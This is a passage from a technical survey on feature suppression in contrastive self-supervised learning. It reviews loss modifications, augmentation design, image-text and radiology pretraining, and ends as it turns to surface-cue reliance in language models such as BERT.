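Lowering the temperature trades one feature for another, so Robinson and colleagues looked for a change to the loss that would improve several at once. Their method, implicit feature modification, works on the embeddings. It shifts the positive's vector away from the anchor and each negative's vector towards the anchor by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which makes the features currently in use less helpful. The encoder then trains on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss with shifted vectors. The shifted loss has a simple form:

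$$-\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}},$$

where $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the same similarities as before. It takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}$ shows that the change multiplies the weight of every negative by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 7.4 at 0.1. The relative weights of the negatives stay the same, so the method doesn't single out any feature for removal. It keeps the task difficult after the encoder has learned to separate the images.

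On Trifeature, the method improved the representation of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On ImageNet-100, it raised accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On lung scans, it raised the share of variation in breathing-test results that a linear model explained from 0.566 to 0.615. It helped only slightly on the photographs overlaid with digits, where suppression was severe. The method is poorly suited to pixel-level cues such as lens faults, and it does not show which features it has discouraged.

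A newer loss compares two kinds of variation directly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, minimise

$$-\log \operatorname{tr}\left[(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\right],$$

where $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the embeddings of one image differ between views, $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the average embeddings of different images differ, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. An encoder lowers the loss by finding directions that separate images strongly compared with their variation between views.

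Wu and colleagues prove that a linear function of the best encoder's output can exactly recover the $d$ features that augmentation alters least, where $d$ is the output dimension. The proof requires a clear gap between these features and the rest, an architecture that can represent them, and uncorrelated outputs with unit variance, a condition the loss as written doesn't enforce. The guarantee doesn't cover core features that augmentation alters heavily.

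The tests so far are small. In one simulated run, with two informative coordinates and 16 noisy ones, a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 85.3% with this loss and 58.0% with SimCLR. In a test of leukaemia diagnosis, a model trained with this loss classified 18 of 24 patients correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 17 for VICReg and 16 for SimCLR. A difference of one or two patients is too small to rank the methods.

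*Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on Robinson's propositions and addresses the uniformity term itself. It proposes unbalanced optimal transport, a looser form of matching, to reduce the suppression that the term can cause.

### Training in stages

Proposition 2 implies that harder negatives make an encoder swap features. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, make use of this by training several encoders and keeping them all:

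1. Train an encoder with the ordinary loss.
2. Group the training images into clusters according to their embeddings. Images in one cluster tend to share the features that the encoder relies on, such as colour.
3. Train another encoder, using only negatives from the anchor's own cluster. Colour no longer identifies the positive, so this encoder has to find something else.
4. Repeat, with negatives that share the anchor's cluster in every earlier stage.
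5. Join the vectors from all the encoders into one long vector.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with SimCLR, implicit feature modification and feature dropout, which disturbs the input images instead of the embeddings. They used Trifeature, celebrity faces, and images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in a separate channel. The table shows linear-probe accuracy in per cent for six of the eight tasks. The last column is calculated from all eight tasks, using the scaled shortfall defined earlier. The reference for each task is the best of these four methods, and chance accuracy is 10% with ten classes and 50% with two.

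| Method | Shape | Texture | Colour | Photograph | Digit | Smiling | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81 | 99 | 100 | 29 | 98 | 75 | 75% |
| Implicit feature modification | 99 | 99 | 100 | 11 | 99 | 70 | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75 | 73 | 78 | 78 | 86 | 89 | 30% |
| Multistage training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 99 | 79 | 26% |

Implicit feature modification largely solved the problem with shape, but left accuracy on the photographs no better than guessing. Multistage training averages 93% accuracy over the eight tasks, against 82% for feature dropout, but the two methods' accuracies on their respective worst tasks are much closer. Feature dropout loses some accuracy on the easy features, but is ten points more accurate than multistage training at detecting smiles.

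The method's main drawback is that its three stages require training and running three encoders and produce a vector three times as long. The comparison doesn't include three ordinary SimCLR encoders joined together, so some of the gain could come from the extra capacity. Extra capacity is unlikely to explain the jump from 29% to 87% on photographs, since ordinary encoders would probably all suppress the same feature, but it could explain smaller gains.

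The number of clusters also limits the number of stages. With $K$ clusters per stage and $N$ stages, images fall into up to $K^N$ groups, and each group needs enough images to fill a batch. Five clusters and three stages give 125 groups, which requires at least 32,000 images with a batch size of 256. Two clusters per stage avoids this limit but slows progress. With two clusters, the encoders kept ignoring the photographs for several stages and then abruptly switched to them.

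### Adding width, labels or reconstruction

Enlarging the embedding is the simplest correction. The random-bit experiments suggest it helps with a surface feature that has few possible values, such as scanner model, but does little when every image has its own background. Testing two or three sizes on a small training run takes little compute compared with discovering the problem after full pretraining.

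Labels can protect a feature directly. A supervised contrastive loss treats all images of one class as positives for each other, but on its own it tends to merge the subclasses, because telling dog breeds apart doesn't help to match dogs with dogs. Xue and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-100 when they trained with 20 broad classes and probed for the 100 finer ones. Accuracy on the finer classes rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad classes never fell.

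The joint loss is a weighted sum of the supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsupervised}}.$$

In the linear model, its minimum-norm solution keeps both the class and the subclass in cases where each loss alone would drop one of them. On CIFAR-100 images with a random bit, the three losses gave these accuracies in per cent:

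| Loss | Broad classes | Finer classes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.1 | 28.1 |
| Unsupervised | 52.3 | 34.1 |
| Joint ($\beta = 0.8$) | 63.9 | 35.7 |

The labelled feature gains 11.6 points over unsupervised training, and the unlabelled one gains only 1.6. On handwritten digits with random bits, the joint loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. The joint loss therefore suits someone who knows one important downstream task and has labels for it, but it offers much less protection for tasks nobody has thought of.

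Li and colleagues added an inpainting loss, a form of masked reconstruction that needs no labels, so that dropping a visible feature increases the encoder's reconstruction error. On images of digits over photographs, accuracy on the digit rose from 14.9% with SimCLR to 88.3%, while accuracy on the background fell from 47.3% to 46.5%. On a set of face photographs, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 87.2% for gender and from 43.9% to 50.0% for age group, and fell by half a percentage point for ethnicity.

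The method also made the choice of augmentations less critical. Removing colour distortion on ImageNet cut accuracy by 22.2 points for SimCLR and 10.7 for MoCo, another contrastive method, but by only 5.1 with the added loss. With the full set of augmentations, the method was no better than MoCo (71.0% against 71.1%), so it is mainly useful for data where good augmentations are unknown. It could produce these results even if the local-minimum theory that motivated it is wrong, because reconstruction penalises a missing feature regardless of why the encoder dropped it.

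The combined method needs a decoder during training and adds a loss weight to choose. It also helps less when there are enough labels for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, SimCLR reached 92.4% on the digits, close to the combined method's 93.3%.

### Image-text training

CLIP and its successors use the same loss with a caption in place of the second view. The encoder has to pick out an image's own caption from all those in the batch, and it can often do so by recognising a few objects. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) describes this as a shortcut that ignores compositional information, such as which object is on top of which. One remedy is to add negative captions that differ from the true one only in such details.

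Long captions usually have their own surface feature, an opening one-sentence summary. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) finds that training concentrates on this summary and weakens the match between the image and the rest of the caption. Removing the summary during training and sampling from the remaining sentences improved retrieval with both long and short captions. *SuperCLIP* (2025) resembles the joint loss described above, but derives its classification labels from the captions, so it needs no extra annotation. A single linear layer on the image encoder predicts these labels.

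Zhang and colleagues applied multistage training to an existing CLIP model. They tested it on pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically despite an obvious difference, such as a rabbit facing left or right. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. They deliberately chose pairs on which CLIP fails, so the low starting point isn't typical. Accuracy on colour and appearance rose from 40% to 80%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. With about 15 pairs per category, that fall amounts to three pairs. The new model had extra training on 12 million captioned images, and they didn't compare it with a CLIP model given the same amount of ordinary extra training.

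Medical reports create a different problem, because many of them are true of the same image. "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) applies to a large share of chest X-rays, yet the standard loss treats every report but one as a negative. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (Gao, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if $m$ texts in the batch are true of an image, an encoder that uses only medical facts can't distinguish between them. It gives each a probability of at most $1/m$, so its loss can't fall below $\log m$, or about 2.8 with 16 matching texts. To go lower, the encoder has to use something else that links an image to its own report, such as a marker on the film or a radiologist's wording.

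Training on chest X-rays followed this prediction. Gao and colleagues tested the encoders without further training, measuring the chance that a random positive case ranked above a random negative one. When they trained on whole reports, this score peaked at 66.1% and then fell to 60.1%, while the training loss kept falling. A classifier trained on labels with the same network did not decline in this way, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. After the peak, the model's score for locating an enlarged heart dropped from 39.4% to 21.3%, as its attention moved from the heart to markers and medical devices. The Trifeature comparison did not show this pattern, in which the loss falls and the features get worse within a single training run.

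The same analysis explains why very large batches failed, with the model learning almost nothing at a batch size of 1,024. At the start of training, one part of the gradient favours all the true texts over the false ones, and another favours the image's own text over the other true ones. If a tenth of the other texts in a batch of 1,024 are true of the image, the squared length of the second part is over a hundred times that of the first.

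Their correction, CorLIP, counts a text as a positive whenever all its medical claims agree with the image, according to the image's own report. A text-processing program extracts the claims before training, and the architecture stays the same. CorLIP did best when trained on single sentences, which usually make one or two claims. Its score peaked at 81.6% and ended at 81.4%, compared with 68.2% and 66.5% for ordinary training on sentences. Training also worked with batches of up to 2,048.

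That gain of 13 points at the peak would probably be smaller on other data, because the correction used a list of 13 findings closely related to the test labels. With a separate list of 30 findings, the peak was 75.8%. On two other X-ray datasets, the longer list raised scores from 82.1% to 86.6% and from 83.1% to 87.3%. On CT scans, most of the improvement came from switching from whole reports to sentences (67.9% to 75.8%), and the corrected positives added another 3.5 points.

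The list of findings determines which distinctions the encoder is trained to learn. If it merges fluid on the left side with fluid on the right, the loss treats the two as interchangeable and may weaken information that a surgeon needs. If it separates every detail, few texts match and the original problem returns. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a study of audio embeddings, similarly argues that suppression depends on what distinguishes the examples in the training corpus, and that earlier fixes changed the loss or the choice of negatives but not the corpus.

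## Choosing augmentations that do not favour the background

A duck on a lake may fill only a tenth of a photograph, so a small random crop often contains only water. If this crop shares only water with another view of the photograph, a joint-embedding encoder can match the two only by the water. Whether the encoder learns the duck or the background therefore depends partly on which images the augmentations make hard to tell apart.

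### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe augmentation as a graph whose nodes are all the possible views. The link between views $x$ and $x'$ has weight

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar{x})\right],$$

where $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns the photograph $\bar{x}$ into $x$. The weight is the chance that augmenting a random photograph twice produces this pair. Two photographs are therefore close in the graph if augmentation can easily turn them into the same view. Two very different bulldogs may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can still connect them. The chain runs through all the photographs that could exist, since two images in an actual training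 set almost never produce exactly the same view.

The spectral contrastive loss connects this graph to training:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term rewards similar vectors for two views of one image, and the second penalises any overlap between the vectors of unrelated views. HaoChen and colleagues show that, up to a constant, this loss equals $\|\bar{A} - FF^\top\|_F^2$. The matrix $\bar{A}$ holds the link weights, normalised for how common each view is, and $F$ holds the encoder's vectors, rescaled in the same way. If the encoder outputs $k$ numbers, $FF^\top$ has rank at most $k$, so the encoder best approximates $\bar{A}$ by keeping the eigenvectors with the $k$ largest eigenvalues.

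HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear probe on this encoder makes few errors under three conditions. A classifier must be able to recover the label from almost any single view, the graph must not split into too many loosely connected clusters for the encoder's number of outputs, and the network must be able to represent the minimum of the loss. A crop that shows only water violates the first condition when the label is the bird, but not when it is the background. The theorem applies to any labelling, so it can guarantee that a probe predicts the background accurately.

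Stronger augmentation is a common recommendation, and *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives a reason for it: the encoder can bring different images of one class together only if their views overlap. But strong crops also create overlaps between images of different classes that share a background, so the effect depends on which kind of overlap is larger.

### Four groups of birds

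Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, worked through a four-node graph of clocks and butterflies in photographs and sketches. The same calculation applies to Waterbirds. Suppose that the four groups are equally large and that one node stands for each. In the order landbirds on land, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, the link matrix is

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} \rho & s & v & \gamma \\ s & \rho & \gamma & v \\ v & \gamma & \rho & s \\ \gamma & v & s & \rho \end{bmatrix}.$$

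The link within a group has strength $\rho$. Groups with the same background but different classes have a link of strength $s$, groups with the same class but different backgrounds have one of strength $v$, and groups that differ in both have one of strength $\gamma$. The matrix is so symmetrical that its eigenvectors are simple patterns of signs:

| Direction | Pattern | Strength |
|---|---|---|
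| Constant | $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $\rho + s + v + \gamma$ |
| Background | $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | $\rho + s - v - \gamma$ |
| Class | $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | $\rho - s + v - \gamma$ |
| Whether bird and background match | $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ | $\rho - s - v + \gamma$ |

Multiplying the first row of $A$, the background row, by the pattern gives $\rho + s - v - \gamma$. Each of the other three rows gives the same number multiplied by the sign of that row's entry in the pattern.

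The strength of the background direction minus that of the class direction is $2(s - v)$, so the background is stronger when $s$ exceeds $v$. For example, if $\rho = 10$, $s = 4$, $v = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the four strengths are 17, 11, 7 and 5. An encoder with two outputs uses one for the constant and the other for the background. It then gives landbirds and waterbirds on the same background identical vectors, so the class is completely suppressed. With a third output, it also keeps the class, because $v$ is larger than $\gamma$.

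Real photographs also differ in ways such as pose, lighting and colour, and each adds directions that compete for the encoder's outputs. A weak class direction could therefore be lost even from an encoder with hundreds of outputs.

### What a probe does with both directions

An encoder with three outputs places the four groups at the corners of a rectangle, with background varying along one side and class along the other. Whether a classifier uses background or class depends on the labelled examples it gets.

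Suppose the labelled set contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, which sit at opposite corners. A max-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, so the boundary crosses the diagonal between these two groups at a right angle. In the example above, a landbird on water scores 7 for its class and −11 for its background, so the classifier classifies it as a waterbird. The classifier gets both missing groups wrong exactly when $s$ exceeds $v$.

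A balanced labelled set contains all four combinations of class and background, so background alone can't separate the labels. The classifier with the widest margin uses only the class direction, however strong the background is. Shen and colleagues get the same result with labels from only one domain. If all the labelled images are sketches, the style doesn't vary, so the classifier uses only the class direction and also works on photographs.

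This matters for interpreting *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which applies the four-group graph to surface features. The paper argues that a max-margin classifier can rely on the surface feature even after pretraining on equally large groups. That can happen if the labelled data are biased, but the paper's probes were trained on balanced data, so the margin can't be the reason when one fails. Either the encoder has lost the class direction, or that direction is too weak to detect against the variation within groups.

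Their notation also contains a slip. They define $\alpha$ as the link between groups that share the surface feature and $\beta$ as the link between groups that share the class, but swap the two in the equation for the toy model. In the corollary, they then give the surface feature the smaller margin but still conclude that a max-margin classifier prefers it. With $s$ and $v$ as defined above, the surface feature has the larger margin when $s$ exceeds $v$, which agrees with their conclusion.

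### Measuring the links

To estimate the links in real data, Hamidieh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations to tell each pair of groups apart. They then tested it on heavily augmented images and used its error rate as the strength of the link:

| Dataset | Same surface feature ($s$) | Same class ($v$) | Both different ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.3 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
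| CelebA | 10.4 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MetaShift | 16.3 | 13.6 | 5.0 |

The surface feature creates the stronger link in all four datasets, though only narrowly in MetaShift. But an error rate is an imperfect measure of what augmentation does. A classifier may confuse two kinds of bird because a crop has removed the bird, or because it could hardly tell them apart even in the full image. Anyone repeating the test should also run it on unaugmented images to see how much augmentation increases the error rate.

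The choice of classifier can reverse the order of $s$ and $v$. On DomainNet, a collection of objects in several visual styles, Shen and colleagues found an $s$ of 32.9 and a $v$ of 27.4 with classifiers trained from scratch, but 1.4 and 4.6 with a fine-tuned CLIP. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, the class link was clearly stronger (36.6 against 21.4), so standard augmentations don't favour the surface feature in every dataset.

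The links seem to predict how well an encoder transfers between domains. In 12 pairs of DomainNet styles, a formula based on $v/\gamma$ and $s/\gamma$ explained 78% of the variation in how well a contrastive encoder transferred from one style to another, and $v/\gamma$ mattered far more. Twelve points are few for a formula with two fitted exponents, so an intervention on Living-17 is better evidence. Shen and colleagues pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which removed the images that link the domains. Accuracy on the new domain was 4 to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size.

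### Why balancing the groups did not help

Hamidieh and colleagues trained SimSiam, a joint-embedding method without negatives, from random weights on five biased datasets. The fifth was Spurious CIFAR-10, in which coloured lines across the image usually indicate the class. They also tried three ways of resampling the pretraining images by group: matching the group proportions of the validation set, discarding images from the large groups until all groups were the same size, and repeating images from the small groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a balanced linear probe.

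| Pretraining set | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | Spurious CIFAR-10 | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, average | 81.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 75.1 | 50.7 |
| Original, worst group | 77.5 | 80.7 | 42.3 | 43.4 | 48.3 |
| Matched, worst group | 75.8 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 35.2 | 51.3 |
| Images discarded, worst group | 77.8 | 70.1 | 46.2 | 29.0 | 48.8 |
| Images repeated, worst group | 81.6 | 75.4 | 45.1 | 24.1 | 48.0 |

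(Their summary of the resampling results prints 75.4 as the original score on coloured MNIST. That is the score with repeated images, and the differences in the same summary only make sense with a baseline of 80.7.)

On Waterbirds, even the average accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Hamidieh and colleagues also measured the links in the encoder's representation. Classifiers confused landbirds and waterbirds on the same background 44.9% of the time, but confused land and water backgrounds only 9.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer worked for the supervised networks discussed earlier, but this encoder represents the background well and the bird hardly at all, so a retrained layer would have little information about the bird to use.

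Resampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Spurious CIFAR-10 by 8 to 19 points and raised it on CelebA by at most 4. One explanation, based on the graph, is that balancing changes the sizes of the groups but not the links that augmentation creates between them. A more ordinary one is that discarding or repeating images leaves less variety to learn from. Average accuracy on Spurious CIFAR-10 also fell, from 75% to 53% when images were discarded and to 57% when they were repeated, so the loss of variety probably caused much of the drop. Adding new images of the rare groups would be a fairer test of balancing.

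### Making the second view with a pruned network

Hamidieh and colleagues' remedy, LateTVG, changes the encoder instead of the image. At each training step, the ordinary encoder processes one view, and a copy with the smallest weights in its last few layers set to zero processes the other. Training pulls the two outputs together. The method needs no labels during pretraining and adds little computation. They suggest that pruning makes a network forget rare examples first, which would raise the loss on those examples and give them more influence, but they didn't test this mechanism directly.

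The table gives worst-group accuracy with a balanced probe. The last column is for a SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet and never trained on the biased dataset.

| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, mean of top five settings | SimSiam from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7 | 83.1 | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| MetaShift | 42.3 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 69.5 |
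| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4 | 61.4 | 54.6 | – |
| Waterbirds | 48.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 79.3 |

The most striking result, a jump in worst-group accuracy on MetaShift from 42.3% to 79.6%, can't be right as reported, because the average accuracy listed beside it is 70.1% and no classifier can do better on its worst group than on average. Waterbirds and coloured MNIST have the same problem. The worst-group and average figures may come from different models. The means over the top five pruning settings are consistent and suggest gains of about 18 points on MetaShift and 4 on Waterbirds, with a loss of about 4 on coloured MNIST. Even these means are somewhat optimistic, since they leave out the weaker settings.

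LateTVG strengthened the class link in the encoder's representation on all four datasets where Hamidieh and colleagues measured it. On Waterbirds, the class link rose from 9.4 to 13.5, but the background link stayed at about 45. In a test on 15 ImageNet classes with strong background cues, LateTVG also reduced accuracy on intact images. The least harmful pruning setting lowered it from 79.5% to 78.0%, and another setting lowered it to 68.4%. With the least harmful setting, accuracy on images whose object had been replaced by copies of its surroundings fell from 58.1% to 52.1%, as hoped.

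The tests on the five biased datasets used small encoders (ResNet-18, except for a ResNet-50 on CelebA) trained from random weights, so the results are weak evidence about large pretrained encoders. Someone with ordinary photographs would do better to start from an ImageNet encoder, which beat LateTVG's best setting by 23 points on Waterbirds. Labels also help. *SAGE* (2026), which uses class labels and synthetic images but no group labels, reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds.

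### Changing the background directly

The graph suggests a more direct remedy, which is to strengthen $v$ by showing the same object on different backgrounds. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tried three versions:

1. Replace the background with plain grey in some views.
2. Replace it with the background of another image in the batch.
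3. Replace it in the positive pair, and add a negative that has the anchor's background but a different object. An encoder that matches backgrounds will then pick the wrong image.

The second version gives each view a new sample of the irrelevant feature, which is the kind of aligned augmentation required under the linear model of joint embedding. The third version deliberately constructs a hard negative.

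These augmentations raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet by about 1 to 2 points for three joint-embedding methods. With only 1% of the labels, the third version raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2 by 4 points. The encoders also performed better on ImageNet-9, a test set that changes the usual pairing of objects and backgrounds. The augmentations did not improve supervised training or rotation prediction, which fits the idea that they help by making the background less useful for matching views.

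Replacing a background requires a mask that separates it from the object. Ryali and colleagues built a mask generator without human labels, and rough masks were good enough. This works for photographs with an obvious subject, but it is less promising for a chest X-ray or a street scene, where the important object may be small or there may be more than one.

### Augmentations that erase a needed feature

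Making an encoder ignore a feature helps only if no later task needs it. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, is a standard augmentation because it stops the encoder from matching views by their colours. But colour can distinguish two species of flower. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision*, pretrained SimSiam with different strengths of colour jitter. As the jitter got stronger, the representation retained less information about an image's colours, and accuracy at classifying flower species and types of food fell.

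Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured the same kind of loss with rotation. They pretrained MoCo on ImageNet-100 and used linear probes to identify both the object in an image and the image's rotation angle (chance accuracy for the angle is 25%). Adding random rotation to the augmentations cut angle accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% but object accuracy only from 81.0% to 79.4%, so evaluating object recognition alone would have missed most of the loss.

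Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, state the trade-off in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a task with label $y$, the best views $v_1$ and $v_2$ of an image $x$ solve

$$\min_{v_1, v_2} I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y).$$

The views should have as little in common as possible while each keeps all the image's information about the label. The encoder can match views by irrelevant details if they share too much, but it loses information the task needs if they share too little. Tian and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of 64-pixel patches from the same photograph. As they moved the patches apart, accuracy on two object-recognition datasets rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell.

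The constraint contains $y$, so the best views for one task can be poor for another. We also can't tell which features the views share from the total amount of information they share. Two crops that both show only water may share little information, but all of it is about the background.

*Feature Dropout* (2022) proves for a linear contrastive model that augmentations which sometimes destroy the label can help, because they stop the encoder from learning one feature at the expense of others. This is compatible with the graph, in which a crop that removes the bird strengthens the background link, because an augmentation that sometimes removes the background also strengthens the class link. The balance between these two effects matters more than whether every view preserves the label.

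### Keeping the information that augmentation changes

Xiao and colleagues keep both kinds of information by giving the encoder several output heads. One head learns to ignore all the augmentations, while each of the others has to stay sensitive to one. For the rotation head, a view of the same image at the same angle is the positive, and views of that image at other angles are negatives. The heads share one encoder, which therefore has to retain the angle. With rotation added, this method identified the angle 65.2% of the time and the object 80.2%.

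On iNaturalist, a dataset of 1,010 plant and animal species, accuracy rose from 36.2% for standard MoCo to 44.0% with separate heads for colour and rotation. Part of that gain comes from using more augmentations. When both methods used colour, rotation and texture changes, MoCo scored 39.5% and the version with separate heads scored 41.7%, with almost no difference on flowers.

Keeping more information also gives a probe more surface features to rely on. In a version that joins the heads' outputs, adding the texture-sensitive head raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 38.5% to 43.0% but lowered it from 48.0% to 44.1% on images with noise, blur and similar damage. Adding the rotation-sensitive head raised accuracy on both.

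Lee and colleagues use a simpler method, AugSelf. A small extra network receives the encoder's vectors for two views and predicts how their augmentations differed, for example in crop position or brightness. A multiple of the prediction error is added to the usual training loss. With SimSiam pretrained on STL-10, a small set of photographs, AugSelf raised accuracy on flower species from 59.2% to 72.2%. With pretraining on ImageNet-100, it raised accuracy from 88.1% to 90.7%. Across SimSiam and MoCo, both pretraining sets and 11 downstream tasks, accuracy improved in 42 of 44 comparisons. In the other two, one on car models and one on aircraft, it fell by less than two points. AugSelf is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows whether colour or position will matter, though these tests didn't measure worst-group accuracy.

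Simply removing the colour changes is riskier. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) notes that with weak augmentations an encoder can match views by low-level image statistics alone. Its method, AdaSSL, lets the model represent what differs between two views instead of discarding it. Representing these differences can bring the low-level shortcut back, so the method sometimes needs a third view to separate meaningful differences from pixel-level ones.

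The choice of augmentations may matter less at large scale. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that augmentations help large joint-embedding models mainly by making the training data larger and more varied, and less by enforcing invariance. With enough data and computation, removing hand-designed augmentations had only a minor effect on performance. This may not hold when training on only a few thousand images.

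### Designing augmentations for a known task

When the task is known, one can choose crops that preserve the core feature. *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification* (Meena and Seelamantula, 2026) uses photographs of the retina. The main signs of glaucoma are in the optic disc, a small region where the nerve leaves the eye, but DINO's default crops often miss it. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student. If the teacher's crop shows the disc and the student's doesn't, their outputs can match only on features such as general texture.

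They looked for this problem in RETFound, an encoder pretrained with DINOv2 on 1.6 million retinal images. A crop of the optic disc should resemble the full image that contains it more than a crop from elsewhere in the retina. On two datasets, however, the average cosine similarity of disc crops was 0.14 and 0.09 with full images, against 0.58 and 0.56 with crops that had no disc. This check takes minutes and requires only the location of the disc, not disease labels.

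In the redesigned version, the teacher receives two close crops of the disc with the blood vessels painted out, and the student receives three crops of different sizes that all contain the disc. Meena and Seelamantula trained a small vision transformer on 81,000 images with the default crops and with the new ones. They trained linear probes on one of two labelled sets and tested them on seven datasets. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random glaucoma case above a random healthy one.

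| Images used to train the probe | Default crops, mean | New crops, mean | Default crops, worst dataset | New crops, worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 | 0.788 | 0.818 | 0.692 | 0.757 |
| About 78,000 | 0.780 | 0.836 | 0.708 | 0.787 |

The new crops improved the worst dataset more than the mean. They also gave a higher worst-dataset score than RETFound and two encoders trained on retinal images with text. Most of the benefit came from how the crops were divided between the networks. Giving the disc crops to the student and the full images to the teacher lowered the means to 0.741 and 0.749, worse than the default. Leaving the blood vessels in lowered the score by only about 0.005.

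The method needs a separate model to find the disc, and its developers tested it only on glaucoma. For a disease that affects the rest of the retina, the same crops could remove the core feature.

Other recent methods rely less on anatomical knowledge. *ActiveAugment* (2026) selects augmentations during training, but its loss uses class labels, so it doesn't solve the problem for unlabelled data. *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) generates a short video from each photograph and uses two of its frames as the views for MoCo or DINO. This adds movement and changes of viewpoint that crops and colour jitter can't produce. Whether it weakens the background link depends on how much the scenery changes between frames. Measuring $s$ and $v$ on the generated views could check this before pretraining.

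## Checking whether a language model prefers surface cues

A language model can rely on surface features of text much as an image encoder relies on backgrounds. It may label one sentence as following from another because they share most of their words, or give a particular answer because the question has a familiar grammatical pattern. Testing for this requires examples where the surface feature and the core feature lead to different answers.

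### What word prediction rewards

A masked language model learns to restore hidden words by minimising

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{-t})\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the hidden word, $x_{-t}$ is the rest of the text and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the word. A next-word model has the same kind of loss but receives only the words before $x_t$.

Some of the cues that lower this loss are grammatical. In "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", the choice between "are" and "is" depends on the subject and not on the nearest noun. Raising the probability of "are" from 50% to 95% lowers the loss on that word by 0.64, so a model has a reason to represent grammatical number. But the loss is an average over all the training text, and such gaps are a small part of it. (Some researchers therefore reweight the domains of the text, or pretrain with a minimax loss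 over parts of speech.)

A pretrained model can represent a feature and still not use it after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from BERT, an early masked language model. After fine-tuning on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, BERT labels "the lawyer followed the judge" as entailing "the judge followed the lawyer". The two sentences contain the same words, and 90% of the training pairs with such overlap have the label "entailment". Yet a classifier can identify who did what to whom from BERT's embeddings with over 90% accuracy.

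Position in the text can be a surface feature too. Many models learn a vector for each position, although meaning depends on the order of the words, not on their absolute positions. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) finds that such models rely on these vectors so heavily that their performance drops sharply when a sentence starts at a later position than usual.

### A test that separates representation from preference

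Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a set of 20 tasks called MSGS. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In this example, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the":

| Stage | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Label |
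|---|---|---|---|---|
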